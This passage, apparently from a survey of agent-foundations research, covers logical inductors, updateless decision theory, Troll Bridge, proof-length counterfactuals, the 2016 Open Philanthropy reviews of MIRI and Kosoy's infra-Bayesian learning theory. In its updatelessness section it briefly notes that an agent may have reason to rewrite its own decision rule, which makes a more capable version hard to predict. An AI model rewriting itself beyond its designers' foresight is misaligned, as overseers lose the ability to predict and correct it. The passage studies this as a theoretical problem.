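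This optimism is dangerous when the list of models is infinite. Suppose that pressing a button always gives an electric shock. In one model, the shocks stop after the first press and rewards follow forever. In another, they stop after the second press, and so on. However many shocks the agent has had, in some model the next press is the last painful one, so the agent keeps pressing.

Even with a finite list of strategies, researchers found it hard to say when the theory works. The original paper's theorem that the agent's second step does at least as well as every strategy on the list is false. Suppose two copies of the agent each go left or right, and each scores 1 if they match. "Always left" and "always right" each score 1 when both copies use the same one. Since they are equally good, the agent mixes them half and half, so the copies match only half the time and score 1/2 on average.

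Researchers also disagreed about the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. In one model, the opponent adapts to whatever strategy the agent puts in, so going straight looks best because the opponent would swerve. If both drivers are copies of the agent and both use this model, they crash. For a time, this seemed a good reason to abandon the theory. One defence was that repeated crashes would show that the model was false. The reply was that the first step checks a model only by putting in the agent itself, and the model correctly predicts that two copies of the agent will crash. The answer may depend on which models the theory allows. In 2018, it was still an open question whether the theory does well on a suitably defined class of fair problems.

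*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) later returned to the idea of testing promises. The agents it describes keep testing hypotheses about how to earn high rewards, and follow the ones that lead to the promised rewards.

### Choosing as if one did not yet know

Garrabrant's second obstacle is information that an agent would do better to ignore. *Embedded Agency* illustrates it with a card game. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that it is High, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is Low, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows a Low card, Bob will know that a hidden card is High, and she will lose $1 whenever her card is High, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob always says 50% and she loses 25 cents each time.

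Before the deal, Alice should therefore decide never to show her card. If she then sees a Low card, she has a reason to show it anyway, and an excellent judge of her character will know whether she would. An updateless agent keeps the card hidden because it follows the policy that looked best before it saw the card.

Garrabrant's version for logical inductors has a hidden bit b, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent knows b when it chooses. A much more powerful inductor Q does not, but it can predict exactly what the agent would do in either case. The payoff is

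U_n = (A_n + 100 × b_n × Q_n(A_n = 5 | b_n = 0)) / 1000.

When the bit is 1, the agent gets a large bonus if Q predicts that it would have taken the 5 had the bit been 0. Leaving out the division by 1,000 again, the main policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Payoff if b = 0 | Payoff if b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always take the 5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
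| Take the 5 if b = 0, the 10 if b = 1 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |

The inductor-based agent takes the 10 whenever it isn't exploring, which is the worst of these policies. If b is 0, there is no bonus to earn. If b is 1, the bonus depends on what the agent would have done if b had been 0, and it can no longer affect that.

Exploration doesn't cause the problem this time. Q predicts the exploration, so an agent that had to choose before learning b would find that taking the 5 yields 55 on average and taking the 10 yields 10, and would learn to take the 5. Garrabrant thought this was the more serious aspect of the example. Before it learns b, the agent would want to commit to a different rule from the one it will use afterwards, so it has a reason to rewrite itself. That makes it hard to predict what a more capable version of the agent would do.

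An ordinary Bayesian agent can avoid the problem. It starts with a set of probabilities, called its prior, and forms its current beliefs by updating the prior on what it observes. It can therefore go back to the prior, calculate the average payoff of each policy and follow the best one. A logical inductor has no such starting point, because its early prices may be nonsense and its later prices are not the early ones updated on the theorems proved since.

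The difficulty is the same when the hidden fact is the result of a calculation. Suppose a reliable predictor looks at a distant digit of π. If the digit is even, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If the digit is odd, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 in the even case. Before calculating the digit, an agent should value the policy of paying at $4,950. Once it knows that the digit is even, paying seems only to lose it $100.

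After *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant turned to a version of updateless decision theory that could handle such cases. He hoped that a new way of viewing logical induction, proposed in his post *Universal Inductors*, would help. A universal inductor starts out uncertain about which mathematical theory it is reasoning about, so it seemed to offer a prior that the agent could return to. *A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* explains that the agent needs to be uncertain about the result of a calculation, whereas a universal inductor is uncertain about which theory is true. For example, a short program can generate all the digits of π, while a sequence that matches π for a long time and then departs from it needs a longer description. A powerful universal inductor therefore assigns high probability to the correct digits even without being told that it is reasoning about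 PA.

### Averages and early decisions

*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (May 2017) tried to avoid using a prior. The agent treats its problem as one of an infinite series, such as one π game for each successive digit, and follows the strategy with the best average payoff so far. Paying averages about $4,950 and refusing averages nothing, so it pays. If the averages converge and the effects of early mistakes eventually become negligible, the agent does about as well in the long run as the best strategy on its list.

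The method does not address the first obstacle, because it assumes that the agent already has a reliable account of what each strategy would have earned. The agent's decision also depends on how the designer chooses the series. If the series includes only the even digits, paying loses $100 every time and the agent refuses, although it faces the same choice.

The most successful repair came at the end of that year, in Demski's (2017) *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. An inductor that has run for only a short time, say log n days, first chooses a policy, which then determines how the agent uses the prices of day n. In the π game, the early inductor can't yet calculate the digit, so it chooses to pay.

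This also changes what the agent learns from exploration, because it now explores by trying whole policies at random. The early inductor can't predict which policy will come up, so its conditional prices are based on real experience. An inductor or predictor that runs for longer can work out the choice and respond to it. *Predictable Exploration*, from October 2017, had aimed for this combination. An agent that tries the policy "take the 5" gets the reward for being predicted to take the 5, so it learns the policy's true value.

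Policy selection also handles Agent Simulates Predictor, as long as the early inductor stops well before the predictor does. Probability has a clear advantage over proof here, because a proof-based agent would need to stop early enough for the predictor to follow its reasoning, but late enough to have checked that the predictor is sound. A comment on *Predictable Exploration* argues that the bounded version of Löb's theorem makes it very unlikely that any length of search meets both conditions. An inductor can learn to trust a predictor with stronger axioms without proving that they are sound, so a suitable stopping time probably exists.

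Demski nevertheless called policy selection a "dirty trick", because the theory doesn't determine how long the early inductor should run. It must run long enough that it doesn't choose a policy based on nonsense, but not so long that it learns the facts it was supposed to ignore. Proof-based agents had a similar problem with their search limits.

Years later, Richard Ngo asked why an even earlier inductor shouldn't choose the stopping time. Martín Soto replied that somebody would still have to decide how long that inductor runs. He thought there was no general solution, because a designer who knew exactly which information the agent should ignore would already have had to think about that information. Demski also expected policy selection to fail on a problem called Troll Bridge, no matter how long the early inductor ran.

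## Troll Bridge, a problem that defeats both kinds of agent

In the Troll Bridge problem, an agent can cross a river by bridge or by wading. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses it for a bad reason, such as reasoning from inconsistent axioms. Crossing the bridge safely is worth 10, wading 0, and being on the bridge when it blows up −10. The results come from Sam Eisenstat. Abram Demski, who wrote the standard explanation, *Troll Bridge*, thinks Tsvi Benson-Tilsen came up with the troll story.

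The first version uses a repaired proof-based agent, which takes the action with the highest provable payoff. That agent gets the $10 in the five-and-ten problem, so its failure here isn't caused by a careless proof search.

### Why the proof-based agent refuses to cross

For this agent, the troll's test is whether PA is inconsistent:

```
U():
    if A() = cross and PA is inconsistent: return -10
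    if A() = cross:                        return 10
    otherwise:                             return 0

A():
    for each payoff u in the order 10, 0:
        for each action a in the order cross, wade:
            if PA proves "A() = a → U() = u": return a
    return wade
```

PA is consistent, so an agent that simply crossed would get 10. This agent wades.

The chicken rule is implicit, as in the earlier agent of this kind. If PA proved that the agent does not cross, the agent would find a proof that crossing yields 10 and would cross. PA could also prove that the agent crosses, so PA would be inconsistent.

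Let P be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". The following argument can be carried out inside PA:

1. Suppose that P has a proof.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. Its code allows this only if PA proves that crossing pays 10 or that crossing pays 0.
3. PA then proves two different payoffs for crossing, so it proves that the agent does not cross.
4. Because of the implicit chicken rule, PA is therefore inconsistent. The troll destroys the bridge and the payoff is −10.
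5. So if P has a proof, P is true.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. PA also proves that wading yields 0. If PA is sound, the agent finds no proof that another action yields more, so it wades.

Demski's version makes the two suppositions in the opposite order and applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses. A reader pointed out that this step isn't valid in general, because the theorem requires a proof of □P → P that doesn't rest on a further supposition. The version above avoids the problem by starting with the supposed proof.

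The agent's refusal to cross is defensible, because PA cannot prove its own consistency and so the agent could never prove that the bridge is safe. Demski objects to the agent's reason for refusing. The agent should be unsure whether the bridge would hold, but it is certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed. It also reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

### The same refusal with probabilities

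An agent with degrees of belief should be able to weigh the risk. With these payoffs, it should cross if it thinks that the bridge will probably hold. Demski considers an agent that is certain of everything PA proves and applies three rules in order:

- If the probability of crossing is 0, cross.
- If the probability of wading is 0, wade.
- Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected payoff, and wade if they are equal.

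The first two rules together form a probabilistic chicken rule. The troll now destroys the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first rule.

Suppose again that P has a proof and that the agent crosses. The agent is certain of what PA proves, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from wading, and the third rule would make it wade. It must therefore have crossed because of the first rule, so the troll destroys the bridge. So if P is provable, P is true, and by Löb's theorem PA proves P. The agent therefore expects −10 from crossing and wades.

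The probabilistic agent refuses to cross however small the loss from being blown up. Suppose the loss is only a millionth of a point. Even a 1% chance of the bridge holding would then justify crossing, because the expected value would be about 0.1. But the agent is certain that crossing would end in an explosion, so it refuses however confident it is that its logic is consistent. If it crossed for the sake of the expected 10 points, the troll would leave the bridge alone. Its refusal looks like a mistake, whereas the proof-based agent's could be seen as caution.

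The argument depends on how the agent breaks ties. If the agent crossed when the expected payoffs were equal, Demski would change the troll so that it also destroyed the bridge after a tie. He accepts that the troll has to be tailored to the decision theory under test. An agent therefore can't easily escape the problem through a small change to its code, although the problem doesn't show that a single troll defeats every agent.

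Another reader objected that the argument assumes logical omniscience. An agent that hasn't found the proof of P may still expect crossing to go well. If "has a proof" means "the agent's limited search finds a proof", the ordinary form of Löb's theorem no longer applies. Demski answered by using Critch's bounded version of the theorem, but acknowledged that this needs extra assumptions, since a limited search may not find the right proof.

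### Whether the agent is being sensible

One reader thought the proof-based agent's reasoning sounded sane in plain English. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It has then proved that it is consistent, which means it is inconsistent, and the bridge blows up. It concludes that it had better not cross.

Demski agreed that this wasn't obviously pathological, but compared it with a mistake in chess. Suppose a player sees that putting their queen in danger would force checkmate in four moves. They then reason that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the next moves, so the sacrifice would fail. They reject a winning move because they would take making it as evidence that they are a poor player.

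The reader replied that a weak player may be right to distrust a clever-looking sacrifice. Demski agreed for cases where the player has some independent reason to think the move is bad. The player's reasoning is circular only if they think the move is bad because they expect to blunder afterwards, and expect to blunder only because they think the move is bad.

The proof-based agent has an independent reason to be suspicious of crossing. It acts only on proofs, and a consistent agent could never prove this crossing safe, so crossing really would be a sign that something had gone wrong. The probabilistic agent could cross as a calculated risk, so its crossing is a sign of a fault only because it has already ruled out crossing for any other reason.

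### From the chicken rule to exploration

The obvious remedy is to make the agent cross occasionally and see what happens. But the troll punishes crossing for a bad reason, and a random experiment is not a belief that crossing is a good idea. Demski also argues that exploration is closely related to the chicken rule, through a series of small changes:

1. If you prove that you will not take an action, take it.
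2. If the probability that you will take an action is 0, take it.
3. If that probability is below ε, take the action.
4. Take the action at random with probability ε.

The first two rules are equivalent for an agent that gives probability 0 to exactly the claims PA refutes. The third, which Garrabrant used for logical inductors, extends the second to actions so unlikely that the agent has little experience of their results. The fourth uses real dice instead of the agent's own predictions.

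Under all four rules, the agent learns about an action by considering occasions when it takes that action for an unusual reason, and the troll makes those occasions misleading.

Dropping the chicken rule would bring back the ordinary spurious proofs. Demski calls this a catch-22 because the rule that prevents one kind of misleading Löbian proof allows another.

An agent that explores but does no logical reasoning has a milder problem. Suppose the troll punishes only exploration. An agent that starts out thinking crossing is good will keep crossing, while one that starts out thinking it is bad will cross only to explore, and the punishment will confirm its belief each time. Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) excludes this case from the real Troll Bridge problem because the result depends on the agent's initial beliefs. An agent that respects proofs ends up refusing to cross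 regardless of what it believed at first.

### An inductor that learns to cross and then stops

Demski claims that this happens to an exploring logical inductor too. It may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each day and apparently learning that the bridge is safe. Then it finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing, except when it explores.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* sketches the argument for an agent that uses an early inductor to choose its policy. Suppose that, by this early stage, there is a proof that crossing on day n leads to an explosion. For large enough n, the early inductor's prices closely reflect such proofs, so it chooses a policy that stays off the bridge. If the agent crosses anyway, it must be exploring, and the troll destroys the bridge. So a proof that crossing leads to an explosion would ensure that it does, and by Löb's theorem there is such a proof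 for every large enough n. Running the early inductor for less time only delays the failure, as long as its running time keeps growing with n.

Demski had not checked this sketch in detail, and *Troll Bridge* repeats the claim for logical inductors without a proof. Paul Christiano didn't believe the argument. He suggested considering a trader that has 90% of the initial money and wants the agent to cross. Demski replied that if the inductor jumps to 100% certainty as soon as something is proved, the proof would bankrupt that trader immediately. He expected the same result for an ordinary inductor, which only moves towards certainty, but he could see how this difference might block the proof.

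The answer depends on how the algorithm caps each trader's losses. The standard cap applies only to orders that could lose too much in some open world. Once PA has proved a claim, the claim is true in every open world, so buying shares in it carries no risk. A trader with a budget of $1 can then order a billion shares and overwhelm a much richer trader betting the other way. The inductor comes to believe the proof and the agent stays off the bridge, so Löb's argument appears to work for the standard algorithm.

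The same loophole casts doubt on Garrabrant's five-and-ten example, in which a rich trader kept the agent taking the 5. Once PA has proved that the 10 pays in full, a small trader could place an enormous bet on it and end the rich trader's control of the price. It may even be possible to make an inductor settle on either bill by choosing the order in which proofs arrive, which would bring the old problem of spurious proofs into the probabilistic setting.

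A different limit on trading can get the agent across the bridge. Suppose the number of shares a trader can buy or sell in a day is capped at its budget plus its worst-case gains so far. Small traders can then no longer place huge orders when a new proof appears, and a rich trader who favours crossing can keep the expected payoff of crossing high even if there is a proof that crossing is bad. Such a proof would no longer necessarily stop the agent from crossing. Löb's argument requires that it would, so the argument fails and the proof never appears. The agent crosses, and the rich trader makes money whenever the bridge holds.

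This solution has several weak points. It needs a suitable trader with enough money at the start, and the argument that this trader stays rich relies on a conjecture about gamblers with unequal bankrolls. It also assumes that news of successful crossings doesn't arrive systematically later than news of explosions. Finally, the modified market isn't strictly a logical inductor, because a trader who places rapidly growing bets on proved claims can exploit it, although the theorems in *Logical Induction* still hold for it.

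In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski accepts that an agent can pass Troll Bridge by reasoning logically "but with some looseness". He objects that no principle about beliefs explains why the agent should "hang loose in this one case". When prices lag behind proofs, traders can collect free money, so any ordinary standard for good beliefs favours closing the gap between prices and proofs, even though this improves the agent's beliefs only slightly and makes its decision much worse.

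A reader of *Troll Bridge* suggested that the agent could stop thinking before it reaches the harmful proof. Demski replied that the proof is short, while an inductor needs time before its beliefs are sensible. The agent would have to stop early enough to miss the proof but late enough to have sensible beliefs, which is the same difficulty that policy selection has.

Probability therefore didn't fix the fault by itself. It lets an agent weigh risks that its logic can't settle, but Löb's argument leaves no uncertainty to weigh. The modified inductor avoids the fault only because its beliefs don't have to agree with a proof. Demski doesn't claim that such situations are common, and uses the problem to test theories about what would happen if an agent acted differently.

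### Judging counterfactuals by the length of proofs

Eisenstat originally devised the problem to refute one such theory. At a MIRI workshop, Garrabrant had conjectured that if "φ implies ψ" has a much shorter proof than "φ implies not ψ", then ψ would really follow if φ were true. The participants couldn't find a good counterexample at first and nicknamed the conjecture the "trolljecture".

The idea fits how mathematicians reason about false claims. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* gives the example of Fermat's last theorem. A mathematician can say a lot about what would follow if the theorem were false, because any proof of a contradiction from that assumption is presumably very long. Saying what would follow from a claim that leads to a contradiction in a few lines is much harder.

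Eisenstat's counterexample is the earlier case where action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. PA proves that action 1 pays 0 and has no proof that it pays 10. The conjecture therefore implies that if the agent took action 1, it would get 0 and PA would be inconsistent, both of which seem wrong. Eisenstat's post adds a version in which both proofs exist because the agent searches only proofs of up to n symbols. The length of the proof that action 1 pays 0 grows only in proportion to the number of digits in n. The proof that it pays 10 must be longer than n symbols, since otherwise the agent would find it and take action 1.

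Eisenstat calls the faulty step "causally backwards". The proof assumes that the agent takes action 1 and infers that its proof search must have succeeded, but the search causes the action. With a causal diagram, one would cut the links between the action and its causes before asking what the action leads to, but nobody had a good way of doing this in logic. The proofs in Troll Bridge make the same backward step, from crossing to the reason for crossing.

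*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to fix the conjecture by adding the premise that PA is consistent. Together with "the agent takes action 1", this premise gives a short proof, directly from the world's code, that the payoff is 10. The proof that the payoff is 0 has to use Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so it should be longer. The revised rule gives the right answer in this case, but Eisenstat found a counterexample to it as well.

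A later post, *Counterfactual Induction*, presents a variant of logical induction that uses proof length to give definite answers about impossible worlds. But Demski thinks counterfactuals based on proof length are essentially a generalised chicken rule and have the same problem with trolls.

### Separating two kinds of expectation

Demski compares Troll Bridge to an older puzzle about evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what the agent should expect on learning that it took that action. In the puzzle, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. The theory seems to advise against smoking because smoking is a sign of the lesion. In Troll Bridge, inconsistent logic corresponds to the lesion. A proof-based agent also treats its action as new information, by adding "I cross" to its axioms and deriving what follows.

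Eisenstat took the problem as an argument for a broad form of causal decision theory, in which what the agent expects if it were to cross may differ from what it expects conditional on crossing. Such an agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion and still expect 10 from crossing, so the Löbian argument would fail. Demski objects that bettors can exploit any agent whose two expectations differ, and reports that Eisenstat eventually accepted this objection.

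Demski proposes that the two expectations should agree in every real situation but be free to differ in a hypothetical one. Suppose the agent expects 10 from crossing by both measures, and imagine that it then finds a proof that crossing yields −10. The conditional expectation falls to −10, but the other stays at 10, so even in this imagined case the agent crosses for a good reason and the bridge holds. The imagined proof doesn't make its own conclusion true, so Löb's theorem gives no real proof of an explosion, and the two expectations never differ in reality.

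One reader worried that an agent prepared to ignore a proof might behave badly elsewhere. Demski answered that the agent would never see the proof it was prepared to ignore, and that it could check its expectations by crossing similar bridges many times. In 2021 he had outlined this theory and listed open questions, but had not yet constructed it.

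## The distance from systems that learn

Spurious proofs, the Löbian obstacle and Troll Bridge are faults within theories of ideal agents. Another objection is that these theories describe the wrong kind of machine. The argument runs:

1. People will build advanced AI by training systems on data.
2. Trained systems reason by heuristics, which are rules that usually work but that nobody has proved correct.
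3. A theorem about an ideal prover applies to a real system only if the system closely resembles the prover.
4. So theorems about ideal provers say little about advanced AI.

The objection applies equally to logical inductors, which learn from theorems but do not resemble trained neural networks.

### The 2016 reviews

The best record of how outside researchers judged this work is the review that Open Philanthropy commissioned before deciding on a grant to MIRI. Four of the twelve reviewers were Open Philanthropy's own technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. The others were seven computer science professors and a graduate student.

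The published reviews cover *Inductive Coherence* and two other papers, one on learning with delayed feedback and one by Fallenstein and Kumar on a theorem prover that reasons about its own logic. Reviewers also read Kosoy's 2015 draft. Logical induction was still unpublished, so MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer.

Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, the closest of the three to proof-based agents, deals with programs that check a proof before installing a new version of themselves. Under a suitable assumption about very large sets, its method allows a chain of approved successors of any length, provided the length is fixed in advance. An outside reviewer called the results "an important milestone" and guessed that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project. The reviewer also noted that nobody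 had yet tried the method on an actual self-updating program.

Two of the advisers reviewed the same paper and doubted that practical systems would face the obstacle it addresses. According to Open Philanthropy's collection of the reviews, one expected AI systems to be "heuristic reasoners, which use logic when useful". By 2026, learned systems were producing proofs that proof-checking programs accept. These systems are still not proof-based agents, because their choices are not defined by what they can prove.

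The other adviser agreed with Christiano's essay on self-improvement, and thought that developers would probably have to train systems to reason well and then test how reliable they were. But the adviser thought the question was still open, because nobody knew how future reliable reasoners would work, and they might run into some of the same difficulties as mathematical proof.

The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* objected to its focus on what a system does in the limit. Such a guarantee allows the system to be certain of something false now, as long as it would correct the mistake with more computation. Logical induction has the same weakness. The adviser wanted to know whether a fixed system behaves reasonably, and gave double Q-learning as an example of good research.

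Q-learning is a standard way to train a system by rewards. The system estimates the value of each action and calculates future reward as if it will take the one with the highest estimate, which makes the result too optimistic. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher of the two estimates is 1 three times in four and −1 otherwise, so it averages 0.5. Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, using one to pick the action and the other to value it, which brings the average in this example to the correct value of 0. Researchers had found and explained a fault in a widely used algorithm, and fixing it improved real systems.

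The same adviser thought that results like those in *Inductive Coherence* would follow easily from studying a real system such as AlphaGo. If AlphaGo has a winning strategy from one position, it should also recognise that it can win from any position that lets it move there. The adviser expected that one could prove that such a program, given enough search and training, gets these relations right.

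Open Philanthropy reported a strong consensus among its advisers that MIRI's agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. It had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave $500,000 instead. Open Philanthropy called its view of the agenda's relevance particularly tentative, and noted that Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

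### Soares's replies

Soares agreed that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. He said the systems he had in mind need not resemble theorem provers any more than people do. He expected any general AI to face questions it lacked the computing power to answer by deduction, and logic already provided a precise way to express such questions, using claims like "this program outputs 7".

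He answered the adviser who expected heuristic reasoners by saying that a heuristic that approximates something unworkable probably won't work well either. He added that diagonalization, the technique behind self-referential sentences, can cause trouble for systems that don't use logic.

More training can't solve some prediction problems. Suppose a traffic app learns from data and tells every driver whether a road will be jammed. If it predicts a jam, the drivers avoid the road and there is no jam. If it predicts a clear road, they all take it and cause a jam, so the app is wrong whichever it predicts.

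The reply is weaker for faults that depend on proof. Löb's theorem leads an agent to take the $5 only if the agent acts on whatever its axioms prove. A trained system that has often received $10 for taking the $10 may not approximate such an agent. Applying a theorem about provers to a trained system requires showing what the system's heuristics approximate, and Soares didn't try to show this.

Soares agreed that work like double Q-learning was worthwhile, but thought the machine-learning community was already well placed to do it. In his view, the real disagreement was about smarter-than-human systems. He and the advisers both expected that, by default, people would not have a principled understanding of how the first such systems reason, but he was more pessimistic about making them safe without one. He also thought basic research could change which kind of AI came first, perhaps as much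 as the field had changed when deep learning replaced expert systems, which follow rules written by people.

So Soares accepted the first premise as a prediction, but he hoped to prevent it from coming true. Success looks less likely in 2026 than it did in 2016, because the leading AI systems are still trained neural networks.

In 2017 Dewey wrote that he had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI, an idealised agent based on Solomonoff induction, was a source of inspiration, but he thought this benefit was much weaker than the one MIRI hoped for. He gave about a 10% chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help people build safe AI, allowing for other research that might make it unnecessary. Soares replied that Bayesian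 probability helps researchers design and understand practical methods, and that he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be similarly useful.

### Starting from a guarantee

Kosoy accepted much of the criticism but still wanted theorems. She set out her research programme in 2018 and summarised it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). A researcher following it first states a precise criterion that would make a learning agent safe, and then looks for algorithms that provably meet it. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* calls this a "desiderata-first approach".

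The usual criterion is a limit on regret, the difference between what the best policy would have earned and what the agent earned. Suppose one slot machine pays 60 cents per play on average and another pays 50. Over 1,000 plays, the best policy earns about $600. An agent that plays the worse machine 100 of those times earns about $590, so its regret is about $10. A regret bound is a theorem that limits regret. If total regret grows only with the square root of the number of plays, for example, the average regret per play shrinks towards zero.

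A regret bound describes how well an agent performs regardless of how it works inside, so a system that runs on heuristics can satisfy one. This responds to the claim that theorems apply only to machines that resemble an ideal prover. A comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* argues that every reasonable algorithm for learning from rewards must satisfy some such bound, including those that use deep learning. It concedes that nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior for deep learning or how fast the regret falls, so for now the theory covers real systems only in principle.

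Most regret bounds also assume realizability, which means that one of the agent's hypotheses correctly describes its environment. This is implausible for an agent that is part of the world. In AXRP (2021), Kosoy explained that an agent has to be more complex than its hypotheses, so none of them can fully describe the agent itself. An adviser who reviewed the delays paper had a similar worry about MIRI's approach, and preferred to assume that the agent's models were wrong and make the agent robust to their errors.

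Kosoy's response is infra-Bayesianism. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she describes it as a theory for agents whose environment may not match any of their hypotheses. A hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can describe some features of the world and leave the rest unspecified. The agent judges each policy by the worst case in the set.

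For example, suppose machine A pays $1 with probability 40%, and machine B pays $1 with some probability between 30% and 90%. An ordinary Bayesian agent that treats all the probabilities in B's range as equally likely expects 60 cents from B and chooses it. An infra-Bayesian agent that has no basis for weighting those probabilities compares B's worst case, an expected 30 cents, with A's 40 cents and chooses A, giving up a possibly higher expected payoff for a better guaranteed one.

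### A learner that takes one box

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* applies this worst-case rule to an agent that plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly against a perfect predictor. The agent doesn't know which policy the predictor expects and assigns no probabilities to the possibilities. If the agent does something the predictor didn't expect, the model treats the case as a logical contradiction and gives it a loss of 0, the best possible score. Receiving $1,000,000 also counts as a loss of 0, and receiving only $1,000 counts as a loss of 1.

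| Predictor expects | Agent takes one box | Agent takes both |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 0 | 0 (contradiction) |
| Both boxes | 0 (contradiction) | 1 |

Because the agent considers only the highest loss for each choice, the contradictions never affect its decision. The highest loss is 0 for taking one box and 1 for taking both. A learner that has this model among its hypotheses and keeps its regret low must therefore learn to take one box, which ε-exploration did not ensure.

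The same method handles counterfactual mugging, which is the earlier game with a coin toss in place of the digit of π. If losing $100 counts as a loss of 1 and gaining $10,000 as a loss of 0, the expected loss is 0.5 for paying and about 0.99 for refusing, so the agent pays.

The result depends on how regret is measured. If the agent's earnings are compared with what another action would have earned with the boxes already filled, an agent that always takes one box has a regret of $1,000 in every round, although it receives $1,000,000. An agent that always takes both has no regret but receives $1,000. Oesterheld and colleagues use a version of Newcomb's problem to argue that minimising this kind of regret can mean choosing the policy with the lowest reward. The infra-Bayesian result avoids the problem by comparing the agent's earnings with what another policy would have earned if the predictor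 had foreseen it.

Kosoy said in 2021 that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes" of this type, but the theory fails on one version of Newcomb's problem. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second only if it expects the agent to take only that box after seeing it full. An agent that would do so should get $1,000,000. But the model also includes the possibility that the predictor expects the agent to take both. The second box is then empty, so the agent can't contradict the prediction and the case isn't ruled out. The worst case is an empty box whatever the agent would have done with a full one, so the agent has no reason to adopt the better policy. The theorem that infra-Bayesian agents can approximate the best decision has a condition that excludes this version.

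Researchers have only recently begun to turn the theory into working programs. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presented the first proof-of-concept agent that learns this way. The agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, and in a separate test with an uncertain environment it had lower worst-case regret than standard learning agents. But it handles only simple problems with finitely many outcomes, in which its choices don't affect the situation it faces next. Kosoy's programme is closer in method to machine learning than proof-based decision theory was, but it is still far from the systems that companies train.

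It also has links to mainstream research. Kosoy's master's thesis proves regret bounds for an infra-Bayesian version of a standard learning problem, and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) cites a later paper of hers from the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) now lists learning theory among the research areas of its Alignment Project. A practical reason for the interest, given in AISI's *Learning Theory*, is that a model can do well on the task it was trained for and still act unsafely in a different setting.

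### Whether advanced agents need logic

In 2019 Kosoy and Demski debated whether an advanced agent would use logic at all. Kosoy thought a hypothesis matters only for what it implies about the agent's observations, so a theory of learning doesn't need beliefs about mathematical sentences. Demski replied that a similar argument would make prediction unnecessary, because an agent ultimately wants reward and could learn from rewards alone. Prediction is useful because it lets an agent learn a lot by watching before it has to act, and Demski thought logic similarly lets an agent learn by reasoning before it has anything to watch. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess can improve by thinking through imaginary games.

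Kosoy wasn't convinced that the two cases were alike. Learning theory has natural models of how better predictions lead to better actions, and she knew of none for logic. She wanted a precise statement of what an agent would gain by practising on mathematical puzzles.

She also sketched a way to get the benefit without proving theorems, which she called Turing reinforcement learning. The agent can run any program on a computer for a limited time. If it learns that some process in the world behaves like a certain slow program, it can test, when it is idle, whether a longer but faster program gives the same outputs. If so, it can use the faster program to predict the process in time to act. Kosoy called the idea half-baked and had not worked out the details.

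Her analysis of programs that read each other's source code challenges the proof-based work more directly. Two programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma while running each other, and the run ends at a random moment, so each must always have an answer ready. A program can start with "cooperate", simulate its opponent, and copy the opponent's answer as soon as it has one. Two such programs cooperate, as two FairBots do, but without searching for a proof or relying on Löb's theorem. If the run is likely to last long enough, neither player gains by submitting a different program.

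Demski said that he was trying to understand things people already do, such as judging how likely a conjecture is to be true. Logical induction had given him a standard for doing this well, although people can't be using the algorithm itself. He had also learned from it to think in terms of models that describe only part of the world. Kosoy said that it had influenced her in the same direction, but she didn't think the logic was the important part, and her own programme dispensed with it.

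Their disagreement would narrow if someone proved that practice on mathematical questions improves an agent's regret bound. Demski hoped that learning theory could support such a result, and Kosoy said she would be very interested to be proved wrong.

In 2022 Kosoy criticised MIRI more bluntly, writing that it had been enthusiastic about logic and causal diagrams while mostly ignoring learning theory. Yudkowsky disagreed. He said MIRI had deliberately looked under the streetlights because it wanted to train people in areas where formal criteria make a wrong answer easy to recognise, even for someone inexperienced. Other researchers, he said, were working with standards so vague that they could eventually accept a bad solution.

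The field's history gives his defence some support. Eisenstat refuted the "trolljecture" with a specific counterexample, and researchers found that a published theorem of asymptotic decision theory was false. But a claimed regret bound is also a checkable theorem, so wanting errors to be clear doesn't explain why MIRI chose logic over learning theory.

Kosoy thought that if the work had been a training exercise, it had served its purpose and researchers should move on. If it had come from despair, she thought the pessimism was unjustified, because people had already built theories of this kind, including game theory, information theory and the theory of computation, from vague ideas and little data. She agreed that the work had helped researchers define problems about predictors and successors, but she didn't think it would lead to the solutions.

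## What survived from the proof-based work

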